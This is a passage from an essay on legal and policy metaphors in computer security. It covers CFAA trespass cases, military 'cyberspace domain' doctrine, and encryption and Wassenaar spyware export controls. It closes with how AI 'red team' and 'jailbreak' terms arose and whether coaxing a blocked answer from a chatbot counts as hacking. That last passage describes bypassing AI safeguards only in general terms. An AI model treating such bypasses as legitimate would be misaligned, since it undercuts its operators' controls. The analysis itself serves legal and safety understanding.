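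Laurent Sacharoff argues in *Criminal Trespass and Computer Crime* (2020) that courts and scholars have been debating the wrong words. He thinks "without authorization" clearly means "stay out", and that the problem is mens rea, the state of mind that prosecutors must prove. He argues that the Act, properly read, requires defendants to know that their access is unauthorized. A twelve-year-old who joins Facebook without knowing that it bars children under thirteen would then be innocent, as would many employees in the position of the man in *Citrin*. Yet judges often tell juries only that the defendant must have accessed the computer intentionally, which nearly every user does.

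Sacharoff's solution would still let owners set arbitrary rules for people who know about them. He accepts this as a fault of trespass law in general, since shops and parks have the same power, and concludes that Congress should probably abolish the simple trespass offence and keep the offences that require fraud or damage.

Defenders of a strong law point to actual break-ins. Federal prosecutors used computer crime charges against LulzSec, a group that had breached or disabled more than a dozen online services, and against people who ran networks of infected machines. The Justice Department told Congress that it had no interest in trivial violations, such as checking sports scores at work. Scholars who defend owners' rights, such as Richard Epstein, add that clear property rights help people make bargains, so a company that wants another's data can pay for it. Critics replied that Drew's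 case showed why nobody should rely on prosecutors' restraint. Congress passed neither the longer sentences that the White House proposed in 2011 nor "Aaron's Law", a bill named after Swartz that would have narrowed the Act.

### *Van Buren* and the gate

The Supreme Court finally took up the meaning of "exceeds authorized access" in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, agreed to look up a licence plate in a police database for a local man who offered him money and wanted to know whether the car's owner was an undercover officer. The man was working with investigators, and the plate was fictitious. Van Buren had a valid log-in, but he had been trained not to use the database for personal purposes. A jury convicted him under the CFAA, and the Court reversed the conviction by six votes to three.

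Much of Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion concerns the word "so". Under the Act, people exceed authorized access when they obtain information that they are "not entitled so to obtain". The government took "so" to mean "in those circumstances", which would include Van Buren's improper purpose. Barrett took it to mean "by using a computer that one is authorized to use". On her reading, the word only rules out the defence that the information was available by other means. Someone in the shipping department who opens a forbidden personnel folder cannot defend himself by showing that he could have obtained the same file on paper. Van Buren's log-in gave him access to licence-plate records, so his reasons for obtaining them did not matter. Barrett also relied on Congress's removal of the word "purposes" in 1986, although the Senate committee had said at the time that it was only simplifying the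 language.

Barrett summed up the test as "gates-up-or-down". Project DISCO's *So, the Supreme Court Preserves Security Research from the CFAA* quotes her as writing that "one either can or cannot access a computer system", and the same is true of areas within it, such as files and folders. A person commits the offence by entering an area where the gate is down, but not by entering an open area for a bad reason.

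The majority worried that the government's reading would make criminals of employees who sent a personal email or read the news on a work computer. ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law* reports Barrett's warning that this reading would also criminalize embellishing a dating profile or using a false name on Facebook. Guilt might also depend on how an employer had phrased its policy. Breaking a rule against *using the database* for personal reasons could be a crime, while breaking a rule against *using information from the database* for personal reasons might not.

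In dissent, Justice Clarence Thomas also argued from property, writing that a valet may take your car to park it but not for a joyride. In 1983, an official from Los Alamos had likewise compared unauthorized access to a joyride in a stolen car. The valet comparison fits Van Buren's conduct quite well, so the majority did not win because it had the better metaphor. Its arguments from the text, the Act's history and the danger to ordinary users do not depend on the image of a gate.

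The gate metaphor mattered more to the courts that had to apply the decision. In a footnote, the majority declined to say whether only technical barriers count or whether contracts and policies can also close a gate. The digital rights group EFF called this "a bit odd", since most of the opinion seemed to point towards technical barriers. Paul Ohm, in *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren*, predicted that the metaphor would push judges towards a narrow reading, because people can see a shut gate but not a ban buried in the terms of use.

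Ohm does not want to go as far as Kerr. He argues that a clear cease-and-desist letter, a formal demand to stop, tells people to keep out as plainly as a password does, and that a law that recognizes only passwords gives programmers a privilege it denies to everyone else. His main example is Clearview AI, which copied billions of photographs from social media sites, against the sites' wishes, to sell facial recognition to police forces. If the CFAA gave these letters no legal force, it would not help against such a company. Ohm would require the letter to rest on some other legal right, so that companies could not create crimes simply by posting demands.

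### "Breaking and entering" as a limit

Shortly after *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court told the Ninth Circuit to reconsider *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, the dispute over copying public profiles. In April 2022 the appeals court again sided with hiQ. It mainly considered whether hiQ had done something like "breaking and entering", the phrase the House committee had used in 1984 to explain why unauthorized access should be a crime. The judges used the comparison to limit the crime, reasoning that visiting pages open to everyone is not breaking in.

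The judges in *hiQ Labs Inc v LinkedIn Corp* sorted computers into three kinds: those open to the public, those that require permission the user has, and those that require permission the user lacks. Only access to the last kind can be trespass. They reasoned that the word "authorization" suggests that access is normally closed and that the owner admits particular people. If the owner of a site open to everyone shuts out one visitor, in ordinary English that visitor has been banned, which is different from lacking authorization.

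3Taps, like hiQ, had copied public pages, received a letter telling it to stop and had its internet addresses blocked. The San Francisco judge in the 3Taps case asked what the owner had forbidden and let Craigslist's claim go ahead. In hiQ's case, the appeals court asked whether there was anything to break into and found a serious question in hiQ's favour. This change of reading evidently affected the outcome, but the court also feared that companies such as LinkedIn could create "information monopolies" if they were free to decide who may collect data that they do not own.

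Some scholars doubt the ruling's account of the Act's history. Sacharoff, writing about the Ninth Circuit's first decision, issued in 2019, accepts that the original law protected only sensitive machines. But Congress removed that limit in 1996 when it extended the Act to any information on nearly any computer. He thinks this also removed the distinction between private and public information.

The image of a gate also left practical questions open. In *Once Again, LinkedIn Can't Use CFAA To Stop Unwanted Scraping*, a commentary on the ruling, the law professor Eric Goldman asked what a site must do to lower its gate, whether blocking an internet address is enough, and what happens when a password comes with terms of use. Kieran McCarthy, commenting alongside him, noted that the trial judge who had protected hiQ under the CFAA had also said that LinkedIn might obtain an order against it for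 breach of contract. In November 2022 the judge found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the next month hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and agreed to stop scraping.

### One student, two readings

Suppose a graduate student studying rents writes a program that copies ten thousand listings from a public website. The site's terms, linked at the foot of each page, ban automated copying. The company emails her to stop and blocks her internet address, so she continues from the library. A landlord who supports her research then lends her his password to the members' area, which the terms also forbid. Finally, she guesses another landlord's password and reads his messages.

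If the website is like a house, its owner decides who may enter. She was trespassing from the first listing, or at least from when she learned of the ban. The email and the block remove any doubt, and the landlord could not invite her in against the company's rules. Any access after that is a federal crime, though usually a misdemeanour.

If computer trespass is treated as breaking and entering, the crime requires getting past a barrier. The public listings had no barrier, so copying them was not a crime, even after the email. The borrowed password is a harder case. Kerr would ask whether she stayed within what the landlord had allowed, and she did, but a judge could also compare her with Nosal, who relied on a borrowed log-in after his own access had ended. Guessing the other landlord's password is a crime under either approach.

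Ohm and Sacharoff would both focus on the email. For Ohm, it can close the gate if the company's demand has a legal basis. For Sacharoff, it proves that she knew she was unwelcome. On either view, she may be guilty from then on, even though she has only kept reading pages that the company shows to everyone else.

### The 2022 charging policy

Security researchers had worried about these uncertainties for years. They often do things that a system's owner would forbid, because the owner may not want to hear about flaws. In 2008 Boston's transit authority obtained a court order that stopped MIT students from presenting flaws in its fare system, and in 2011 Sony sued a researcher who had examined the PlayStation 3.

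On May 19, 2022, a month after the *hiQ* ruling, the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. Research counts as good faith if the person accesses a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, takes care to avoid harming anyone, and uses what they learn mainly to make such systems or their users safer. Someone who finds a flaw and then demands money from the owner does not qualify, even if they call it research. The department also said it would not bring charges merely because someone had embellished a dating profile, used a pseudonym on a site that bans them or checked sports scores at work.

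The department did not fully adopt the Ninth Circuit's view. Prosecutors may treat access as unauthorized after an owner clearly withdraws permission in a written cease-and-desist message that the person receives and understands. This part of the policy is closer to Ohm's view than to Kerr's.

Under *Van Buren*, a person's motive does not make access to an open area a crime, but the policy takes motive into account when the area is closed. A researcher who bypasses a password check with a good motive may still have broken the law, but federal prosecutors will decline to charge the offence. The policy does not bind state prosecutors or companies that sue, and private or local bodies had brought the cases against the MIT students and the PlayStation researcher. A later attorney general can also withdraw the policy without asking Congress.

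## Computer networks as a battlefield: the "cyberspace domain"

The US armed forces adopted a spatial comparison for computer networks with much less argument than there was in the trespass cases, where an opponent could always attack the comparison of a website to a house. Their doctrine, the official guidance on how they fight, came to list five "domains" of operations: land, sea, air, outer space and cyberspace, meaning the internet and the computer systems connected to it.

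### How the internet became a domain

In *What's in a Name?* (2020), the political scientist Jordan Branch traced this change through public and declassified security documents from 1984 to 2018. He looked for the dominant terms in each period and the comparisons that writers built on them.

In the 1980s officials wrote about protecting "telecommunications" and "information systems", as in Reagan's 1984 directive. By the mid-1990s the Pentagon preferred the broad term "information warfare". In 1995 the Air Force used it for propaganda, attacks on computer networks and the physical destruction of communications equipment.

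The novelist William Gibson coined "cyberspace" in his fiction in the early 1980s and later called it "evocative and essentially meaningless". Officials at the NSA began to use the word in the 1990s. In 2000 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US officers, described information as a "domain of operations" that would become as important as land, sea, air and space. But they also called it a target, a weapon and a resource, so it was unclear what the new domain contained.

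The Joint Chiefs' 2004 strategy listed "air, land, sea, space and cyberspace domains". A classified 2006 strategy defined cyberspace as a domain, and the deputy secretary of defense made that definition official in 2008. By then most people outside the military had stopped using the word "cyberspace". The Pentagon's 2011 strategy still argued for treating it as a domain, while the 2015 and 2018 versions took this for granted. *Cyber C2* (2024) records that NATO recognized the domain at its 2016 Warsaw summit.

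The military use of the word "domain" was also fairly new. The 1947 law that organized the modern US military referred to operations on land, at sea and in the air without giving them a common name. Branch thinks the armed forces needed one only when they wanted to add something that was not a physical place. Officers then began to write about the internet's "terrain", "high ground" and "borders".

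Branch calls "cyberspace domain" a foundational metaphor, one in which people make the comparison by using the label, without stating it. It can work as a generative metaphor even if nobody notices the comparison.

### Who should defend the networks

Branch argues that the "domain" label helped the military in a dispute with civilian agencies. In 2010 the deputy secretary of defense, William Lynn, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that the Pentagon had recognized cyberspace as "a new domain of warfare". This surprised officials elsewhere in the government. Two from the Department of Homeland Security replied in *Wired* that "cyberspace is fundamentally a civilian space", and suggested thinking of it as a "cyber-ecosystem" instead. Branch considers the point about civilian space weak, because the sea and the air are also full of civilians, and few people object to the navy or the air force.

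Inside the Pentagon, the Air Force also competed to lead on cyberspace, and its officials planned an Air Force Cyber Command. Lani Kass, who ran the service's cyberspace task force, said in *War in the Third Domain*, a 2007 article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, that "cyberspace is a warfighting domain". The Pentagon refused in 2008 to make the new command permanent. In 2009 it created US Cyber Command, which draws on all the services and began work in 2010.

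Branch argues that if officials had described cyberspace only as a complex technical environment, the Air Force could have claimed that it resembled air and space. Once cyberspace was described as one of five domains, it no longer seemed to belong to a service that already had its own domain. The 2009 memo that set up the command used the same vocabulary, citing the need "to secure freedom of action in cyberspace".

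The word "domain" appears in the record of the decision, but it could have supported other decisions. Land, sea and air each have their own service, which suggests that cyberspace should have one too. The Strategy Bridge's *Cyberspace is an Analogy, Not a Domain* (2021) criticized the term for this implication, while Dowd's *New strategy for a new domain* (2025) raised the possibility of a separate cyber branch. Kass had used the same word to promote the Air Force. Since the word suited three rival plans, it cannot by itself explain why the joint command won.

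Money, skills and rivalry offer a simpler explanation. Intruders had broken into important government and company networks in the mid-2000s, so officials were under pressure to act. Defense funding rules make it hard to add a new task across existing organizations, which favours creating a new organization. The Pentagon also controlled most of the government's expertise in network operations, as *National Cyber Doctrine* (2010) noted. Cyber Command shares its head and its Maryland base with the NSA, and Branch himself finds it convincing that this was because the new command needed the agency's resources.

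He replies that such pressures explain why officials acted but not why they chose this solution. This is fair, since they could have given the job to civilians or to one service. But competition between offices can also determine which solution officials choose. The NSA gained control of computer security and then lost most of it in the 1980s, long before anyone in the Pentagon spoke of a cyberspace domain.

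Branch's best evidence is a comparison of how Homeland Security and Cyber Command responded to Russia's interference in the 2016 election. Homeland Security, which has always talked about protecting "critical infrastructure" such as power and communications, concentrated on protecting election systems and reorganized its own cyber offices into a new agency. Cyber Command went on the offensive, and on the day of the 2018 midterm elections it reportedly cut off internet access at a Russian organization that officials blamed for the interference. Its commander, General Paul Nakasone, later defended this approach by saying that the navy does not protect the country by staying in port.

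Branch imagines the two departments swapping vocabularies. The Pentagon's own definition of infrastructure protection lists measures such as backups, guarding and "hardening", none of which involves entering an enemy's systems. An official who thought in those terms would have found the 2018 operation harder to present as ordinary defence. But the departments also had different jobs, and a civilian department was unlikely to attack an organization in Russia, whatever terms it used for the internet.

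### "Cyber Pearl Harbor"

Officials and consultants also compared cyberattacks to Pearl Harbor. In 1991 the security consultant Winn Schwartau warned Congress of an "electronic Pearl Harbor", and in October 2012 Leon Panetta, the defense secretary, warned business executives of a "cyber Pearl Harbor". Panetta described attackers derailing trains, contaminating water supplies and shutting down the power grid, and urged Congress to pass a security bill. The Senate blocked the bill the next month. In February 2013 President Obama issued an executive order that led to voluntary standards instead.

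The phrase therefore did not get Panetta the law he wanted. Branch thinks it also had the unintended effect of drawing attention to one catastrophic strike and away from constant spying and minor intrusions. Betz and Stevens (2013), in *Analogical Reasoning and Cyber Security*, treat comparisons with Pearl Harbor and the September 11 attacks as a common form of threat inflation. They also cite a simulated cyber attack that CNN broadcast in 2010, which opened with the words "We were warned".

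WannaCry, a program that locked more than 200,000 computers in 150 countries in 2017, did serious damage but looked little like Pearl Harbor. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows that the NSA had discovered and kept secret. Hackers stole and published the NSA's code for exploiting the flaw, and other hackers, whom the US and British governments linked to North Korea, used it in WannaCry. Microsoft had already released a fix, but many organizations, including hospitals, had not installed it.

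A military response to the attackers would not have fixed most of these failures. Matwyshyn (2018), in *CYBER!*, argues that corporate and national security are inseparable, and criticizes talk of a "cyber domain" for assuming a separate battlefield.

### Places and germs

Betz and Stevens, of the Department of War Studies at King's College London, considered whether the main comparisons help people understand computer security. They divided cyberspace into three layers: the machines, the software that runs on them, and the ideas that people exchange through them.

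They found strengths in the idea of cyberspace as a place. People grasp it easily, and a trading country such as Britain can usefully think of the internet as like the sea in the age of sail. But owners can disconnect or rewrite parts of the network, which nobody can do to the ocean. Every machine on the internet also belongs to a person, company or country, so it is not a true "global commons" like the high seas.

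Betz and Stevens also quote the security analyst Martin Libicki, who wrote that "there is no forced entry in cyberspace". A harmful message can get in only by a path that the system allows. This is a problem for generals who imagine storming a position and for lawmakers who compare hacking to breaking down a door. The intruder is still to blame, but Libicki's point suggests that closing the path may matter more than chasing the intruder.

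Biology supplied the other main set of comparisons. Computer scientists attached the word "virus" to self-copying programs in 1983, and it fits quite well because a computer virus, like a biological one, is coded information that needs a host. They have since borrowed ideas such as quarantine and immunity. However, people write computer viruses for reasons that may be criminal or political, and officials who think only about infection can overlook those people and their motives.

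Comparisons between computer threats and disease can also use military language. Medicine has long talked of fighting disease, and security specialists now describe the "payload" of a virus. Betz and Stevens concluded that military language appears throughout both sets of comparisons and leaves less room for solving problems together.

### Trying other metaphors on purpose

In May 2008, while the Pentagon was settling its definition of cyberspace, Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico held a workshop to test what other metaphors could offer.

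*Metaphors for Cyber Security* (Karas, Moore and Parrott, 2008) reports the results of an exercise in which the organizers gave participants four invented incidents to discuss. In one, an attack over the network disables air traffic control around New York and kills hundreds of people, and the trail leads to computers in three countries.

The organizers had titled this incident "Attribution", which implied that the task was to find and punish the attackers. Some participants asked whether the money would be better spent securing critical systems. The group then listed the usual metaphors and some rarer ones, along with the defences each brought to mind.

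| Metaphor | Defences it suggested |
|---|---|
| Fortress | Walls, guarded gates and tighter entry when the threat rises |
| Cops and robbers | Tracing intruders and prosecuting them |
| Warfare | Threats of retaliation, deception and stronger defences |
| Biodiversity | Varied hardware and software, so that one flaw cannot bring everything down |
| Markets | Product guarantees, insurance with security conditions, taxes and subsidies |
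| Public health | Safer habits, monitoring, treatment and limits on contagion |

The last three metaphors lead to quite different work from the first three. Someone who thinks of biodiversity will worry that thousands of organizations run the same software, even if there is no known enemy, while someone who thinks of markets will ask why companies can profitably sell insecure products.

The workshop did not test any of its ideas. Karas and colleagues admitted that the market approach was vague about which technologies people should build or buy. The health group imagined software agents that would represent users and look after their own "health", but such agents would also have security problems. The exercise shows that a change of metaphor can change what a group of experts proposes, but not that it changes what a government does.

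### "Cyber war" and diplomacy

Critics of the phrase "cyber war" argue that it has narrowed what governments do together. A state that sees itself at war concentrates on identifying attackers and publicly shaming them, and pays less attention to the insecure devices and unpatched software that make attacks easy for anyone. It also thinks mainly of protecting its own citizens, although an infected computer in one country can harm people in another.

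The critics' main example is a United Nations group of government experts that tried to agree on rules for how states behave in cyberspace. The group grew out of the UN committee on disarmament, and its later talks concerned the laws of war. In 2017 it failed to agree on a report, after Russia, China and Cuba opposed an American and British demand to confirm that those laws and the right of self-defence applied. Cuba's expert objected that this would legitimize "a scenario of war". The laws of war also do not cover most real incidents, which destroy nothing physical.

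Public health and environmental policy offer other models. The non-profit CyberGreen scans the internet for badly configured servers that attackers could use to flood a victim with traffic. It publishes the figures so that countries will clean up their own networks, and it does not accuse anyone of an attack. The critics also propose something like the Paris climate agreement, in which each state would set its own targets for reducing networks of infected machines or disclosing software flaws to the companies that can fix them.

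One difficulty with this proposal is that pollution is usually a by-product, whereas states attack computer networks deliberately. Spy agencies also keep security flaws secret because the flaws are useful to them, and a softer metaphor would not change that.

States had been attacking one another's networks. The US and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry, the Stuxnet program damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, and American forces acted against a Russian organization in 2018. The political scientist Thomas Rid argued in 2012 that no cyberattack had yet amounted to war, because none had been potentially lethal, a means to an end and political all at once. He preferred the terms sabotage, espionage and subversion. But even on his account, governments faced hostile foreign states and had good reason to involve their armed forces.

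The UN talks also involved a disagreement that no choice of metaphor could remove. Russia and China use "information security" to include control over what people read and say, and Western governments feared that a treaty in those terms would restrict free speech. In 2013 and 2015 the UN experts agreed on reports that used the neutral term "information and communication technologies". Branch suggests that this wording may have made agreement possible for a time. It did not settle whether a state could answer a cyber attack with military force, which was one of the questions on which the talks broke down in 2017.

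## Software as a weapon: export controls on encryption and "intrusion software"

American export law classed some software with weapons well before the Pentagon called cyberspace a domain. Under the Arms Export Control Act, the president keeps a Munitions List of military goods that require an export licence. In the early 1990s the list included strong encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In 1993 the FBI began a three-year investigation into whether Phil Zimmermann, who had written the encryption program PGP, had exported munitions without a licence.

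In 1995 Adam Back protested the export rules by fitting the RSA encryption method into a few lines of code and using them as his email signature. Cook's *RSA munitions T-shirt* reproduces the code, which soon appeared on clothing. *Over 500 'Munitions T-shirts' Shipped!* (1995), a seller's post to the Cypherpunks mailing list, claimed that the government had classified the shirt itself as a munition. That was a sales pitch, although the export rules did cover the code printed on the shirt.

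The mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued the government after the State Department decided that his encryption program, Snuffle, was a "defense article" (IT Law Wiki, *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*). A federal judge held that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment. Lippard (2008) recalls in *When t-shirts, coffee tables, and screws are munitions* that, after a 1996 ruling in the case, a traveller could take a book of printed encryption code abroad but needed a licence to take the same code on a disk.

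In December 1996 the government moved most encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Exporters still needed licences, and the judge blocked the new rules as well. An appeals court agreed with her in 1999, then withdrew its opinion to rehear the case. Before the rehearing, the government loosened its rules on open source encryption, and the court dismissed the case in April 2000, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The word "munition" had determined which department was in charge and given protesters something to joke about, but the controls continued for more than three years after the government stopped applying the word to most encryption.

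### Spyware after the Arab Spring

The next attempt to control software exports arose from human rights concerns, after the Arab Spring uprisings of 2011 revealed that governments in the Middle East and North Africa had used Western surveillance products against dissidents. Human rights groups sued a French company over equipment it had supplied to Libya, and the campaign group Privacy International pressed the British government to use its existing powers over such sales. According to Hinck's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (2018), Britain and France took the matter to the Wassenaar Arrangement.

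The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 41 states that agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods to control. It decides by consensus and cannot bind its members, so each one writes the controls into its own law. In December 2013 it added two kinds of surveillance product: systems that monitor internet traffic, and tools connected with "intrusion software". In his testimony, *Statement of Kevin J. Wolf* (2016), the US Commerce Department official in charge of export controls named the sellers that the second entry was meant to catch: Hacking Team in Italy, Gamma, the maker of FinFisher, in Germany, and Vupen in France.

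Congress had a different concern, and in the same month it passed a defence bill that told federal agencies to find ways to control the trade in "cyberweapons", a word the bill did not define. Nextgov's *Agencies to Focus on Illegal Cyberweapons Trade in 2014* (2013) quotes the lawyer Paul Rosenzweig, who doubted that arms control could work. He argued that ordinary weapons take factories to make, whereas cyberweapons are "bits and bytes" that anyone with the skill can write.

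The Wassenaar entries do not use the word "weapon", and they are in the least sensitive part of the dual-use list. But the Arrangement's method came from arms control. Its lists identify goods by their technical features, so the negotiators had to describe spyware the same way.

### What counted as intrusion software

A program must meet both parts of the definition. First, it must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by "monitoring tools", such as antivirus programs and firewalls, or to defeat "protective countermeasures", such as sandboxing, which confines a program to a sealed-off part of the machine.

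Second, the program must do at least one of two things: extract or change data on a computer or phone, or change the "standard execution path" of another program so that it runs "externally provided instructions". That path is the sequence of steps the other program's makers intended. A malicious document that makes a word processor carry out a stranger's commands changes that path.

Notes to the definition of "intrusion software" exclude several products, including debuggers, which programmers use to find mistakes, and software that helps owners track a lost device.

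Wassenaar did not control intrusion software itself. Anyone with an infected phone could have become an illegal exporter by forwarding an email, as Wolf explained. The controls applied one step back, to two groups of things:

- equipment and software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software;
- "technology", meaning technical know-how, for developing intrusion software.

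A spyware company would therefore need a licence to sell a police force the console that sends out the spyware and collects the results, but the program on the victim's phone would not be controlled. Know-how that was already public was also exempt.

"Intrusion" suggests uninvited entry, but apart from narrow exceptions, such as the one for lost devices, the definition applies whether or not the computer's owner agreed. A bank may hire a company to break into its systems and report the weak points, which is called penetration testing. The testers' programs evade antivirus software and run outside instructions, just as a criminal's would.

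### The American proposal

Commerce's drafters suspected that the text was too broad. In May 2015 they published the Wassenaar entries as a proposal for comment instead of a final rule, which Wolf called an "unprecedented step."

The Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) sets out that proposal, which was stricter than it had to be. Exporters would need a licence for every country except Canada, with almost no exemptions. The controls expressly covered penetration-testing products and "proprietary research" on flaws and how to exploit them. Officials would normally refuse a licence for any product that had or supported zero-day exploits, which use flaws unknown to the software's maker, or rootkits, which hide deep inside a system. Under the existing rules on "deemed exports", telling a foreign colleague in the next office about such research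 could require a licence.

Commerce received more than 260 comments in sixty days, and Wolf described "virtually all" of them as negative. The security company Symantec, which then needed fewer than a dozen export licences, expected to need at least 1,000 more. EFF pointed out that the British version of the controls did not cover the reporting of flaws, while the American text could be read to cover it. Commerce withdrew the proposal in late July, according to *Tech Allies Lobby to Keep U.S. Rule From Fettering Security Research* (Lemos, 2015).

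The controls also caused problems outside the United States. In September 2015 Hewlett-Packard, whose Zero Day Initiative ran the hacking contest Pwn2Own, dropped that autumn's event in Japan. Pwn2Own awards prizes for breaking into popular products, and the organisers report the flaws to the makers. Japan had already adopted the Wassenaar controls, and the company blamed the difficulty of getting licences in time. Nobody had refused a licence, and another sponsor might have taken the risk, but a rule about spyware had still led the organiser to drop an event that helps get flaws fixed.

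### Saws and hammers

The Dartmouth researcher Sergey Bratus had predicted the trouble a year earlier. *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software…* (Bratus, Capelis and colleagues, 2014) compared changing a program's execution path to a carpenter's use of saws and hammers. Engineers use Microsoft's Detours library, which intercepts and redirects running programs, to patch and monitor software. BlackIce, the first personal firewall for Windows, installed itself by altering the operating system's execution path, without waiting for Microsoft to provide a way in.

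Bratus (2015), in a comment on the Commerce proposal, described a defensive program that met every part of the definition of intrusion software. Cisco released the program for victims of Teslacrypt, ransomware that locked people's files and demanded payment. It exploited a flaw in Teslacrypt to extract the key so that victims could recover their files.

Governments license many dual-use goods that have innocent uses, but people need to exchange information about software flaws unusually often, quickly and widely. At a January 2016 hearing, printed as House of Representatives' *Wassenaar* (2017), Iain Mulholland of the software company VMware described how one flaw was reported and fixed. The researcher was in Poland, his parent company in the Netherlands, VMware's response team in the United States and Canada, and the engineers who wrote the fix in India. By Mulholland's count, nearly every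 step would have needed a licence, including some conversations between American staff and foreign colleagues across a cubicle wall, while criminals who found the same flaw would not apply for any.

Bratus and colleagues proposed to control "exfiltration software" instead, meaning programs that send data out of a computer without the informed permission of its user or administrator. This definition is closer to what makes spyware objectionable. But nearly all programs send data somewhere, so Bratus and colleagues had to argue case by case that the controls would not cover online shops, advertisers and phone apps.

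### The case for control

Hardly anyone at the hearing or in the comments defended selling spyware to dictators, but they disagreed over whether export controls could stop it. Hacking Team and its competitors, the companies that Wassenaar had in mind, were registered businesses that sold openly to governments. Regulators could inspect their offices and revoke their licences, so the usual objection that criminals ignore licences does not apply to them. Ann Ganzer, who led the US delegation to Wassenaar, said that the 41 members included many of the countries where this technology is developed.

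Ganzer's colleague Vann Van Diepen told Congress that most other members had applied the controls for more than a year "without apparent controversy". Mulholland replied that those countries had smaller software industries to harm. That may be right, but the loss of the contest in Japan shows that the controls also harmed people outside the United States.

Hacking Team's record weakened the case for control. In 2015 somebody hacked the company and published its emails, which showed sales to Ethiopia and Sudan. Italy had adopted the Wassenaar controls and had given the company a licence. A licensing system allows officials to refuse exports, but they may not do so.

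### Back to the negotiating table

Ganzer told the same hearing that the negotiators had meant to control "purpose-built suites" that let an operator take data from a system without its owner's knowledge, and thought the text covered nothing else. Commerce had shown the idea to its volunteer advisers from industry, who had not objected. According to Nextgov's *Wassenaar Arrangement could get a redo over cyber* (2016), Ganzer said that with the information she now had, "clearly we would have negotiated differently".

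Will Hurd, the Texas Republican who co-chaired the hearing, disputed the comparison behind the controls. He said cyber weapons are "not analogous to conventional weapons" because people can use the same code to steal or to protect. He also asked whether an export control body was the right place to deal with the problem.

In March 2016 the commerce secretary, Penny Pritzker, promised to seek the removal of the controls. The other members refused even to narrow them that December. By then 31 of the 41 had already put them into national law. The Americans tried again in 2017 with a more modest request, and in December the members agreed to keep the controls and change three things:

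1. Controlled software now had to be designed for the "command and control" of intrusion software, or to generate or deliver it. The old wording, "operation" and "communication with", had also caught programs that study malware.
2. Software that only installs updates with the owner's authorization was exempt.
3. The controls on know-how no longer applied to "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response".

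Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who advised the American delegation, welcomed the result. Hinck was more cautious, because the broad definition of intrusion software had not changed and some legitimate tools are not used to report flaws or respond to attacks. Moussouris later compared the June 2026 order on AI models with Wassenaar.

### One flaw report, before and after

Suppose a researcher in Boston finds a flaw in a router made by a German company. She sends the company a description of the flaw, a demonstration program that uses it to take control of a router, and her private notes on how to make the attack work reliably despite the router's protections. The company's engineers also ask for the tool she wrote to generate such attacks, so that they can test other models.

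| What she sends | Under Commerce's 2015 proposal | Under the US rule based on the 2017 text |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the flaw and its cause | No licence | No licence |
| Demonstration program | No licence | No licence |
| Unpublished notes on building the attack | Possibly a licence | No licence, as vulnerability disclosure |
| Tool that generates attacks | Licence | Controlled, but a standing exception covers it |

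The 2015 column follows Commerce's published answers to common questions. The demonstration program was intrusion software, which export controls did not cover. The notes were know-how for developing it. They would have been exempt if the company was going to publish them, but makers of power grid equipment, for instance, often keep such details secret because their customers cannot install a fix quickly. Bratus warned that a company with only the demonstration might block that one attack and leave the underlying flaw unfixed.

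Since 2017 the notes have been exempt because of who receives them and why. Wassenaar defines vulnerability disclosure as reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them, in order to get it fixed. If she sold the same notes, unchanged, to a broker who supplies spy agencies, the exemption would not apply.

### Permission comes back

Commerce put the revised controls into American law with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021), which took effect in March 2022. The rule created the standing exception in the table, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, which lets companies ship controlled tools to most countries without applying for a licence. The exception excludes the most heavily restricted countries and many foreign governments. Commerce roughly estimated that the rule would add 170 licence applications a year, far fewer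 than the 1,000 that Symantec alone had expected in 2015.

The exception also does not apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the tool to affect a computer system or its data "without authorization" from the system's owner, operator or administrator. Commerce had reused the central phrase of the CFAA. It suits export control better than a list of techniques does, because permission distinguishes a penetration tester from an intruder. A company that sells phone-hacking software to a foreign police force cannot use the exception even if the police have a warrant, since the phone's owner has not agreed. The company has to apply for a licence, and an official decides whether to grant it.

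The test still depends on what exporters know about their customers, who may lie. In May 2022 Commerce added the same condition to its exception for encryption products, to close what Mondaq's *BIS revises export controls on cybersecurity items used for malicious cyber activity* (2022) describes as a potential loophole. Without the condition, exporters could have shipped some hacking tools under the rules for encryption, which had been loosened since the time when it was controlled as a munition.

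## "Red team" and "jailbreak" enter AI, and whether a jailbreak is hacking

The US export rules on hacking tools came to depend on whether a computer's owner had given permission. AI companies give almost anyone permission to type into their chatbots. A user who coaxes out an answer that the company meant to block has bypassed a restriction, but only by using the text box the company provided. Lawyers disagree about whether this is hacking, and they argue using terms that AI researchers had already borrowed from computer security.

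### "Attack" and "red team"

Researchers who study machine learning failures have long used the word "attack" for deliberate attempts to cause them. In the 2000s they applied it to spammers' rewording of emails to get past filters. The term spread after 2013, when researchers found that changes to a picture too small for a person to notice could make a program mislabel it.

The word fits because somebody is trying to defeat a system, but it also suggests a crime. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) considered several such attacks under the CFAA. If a doctored image cost a bank money, for example, prosecutors could argue that the sender had knowingly transmitted code that caused damage, because a computer converts the image into code. The paper also acknowledged that the Act mostly concerns entering or damaging computers, and that a misleading picture may do neither.

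Red teams had permission in the Cold War exercises that gave them their name, and later in computer security. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes a security red team as a group "authorized to emulate an adversary's attack". It explains that people in AI use the term for tests of a wider range of flaws, including tests by outsiders who may not have the company's consent. The term still sounds respectable, although the testers may now lack the permission that made the practice lawful.

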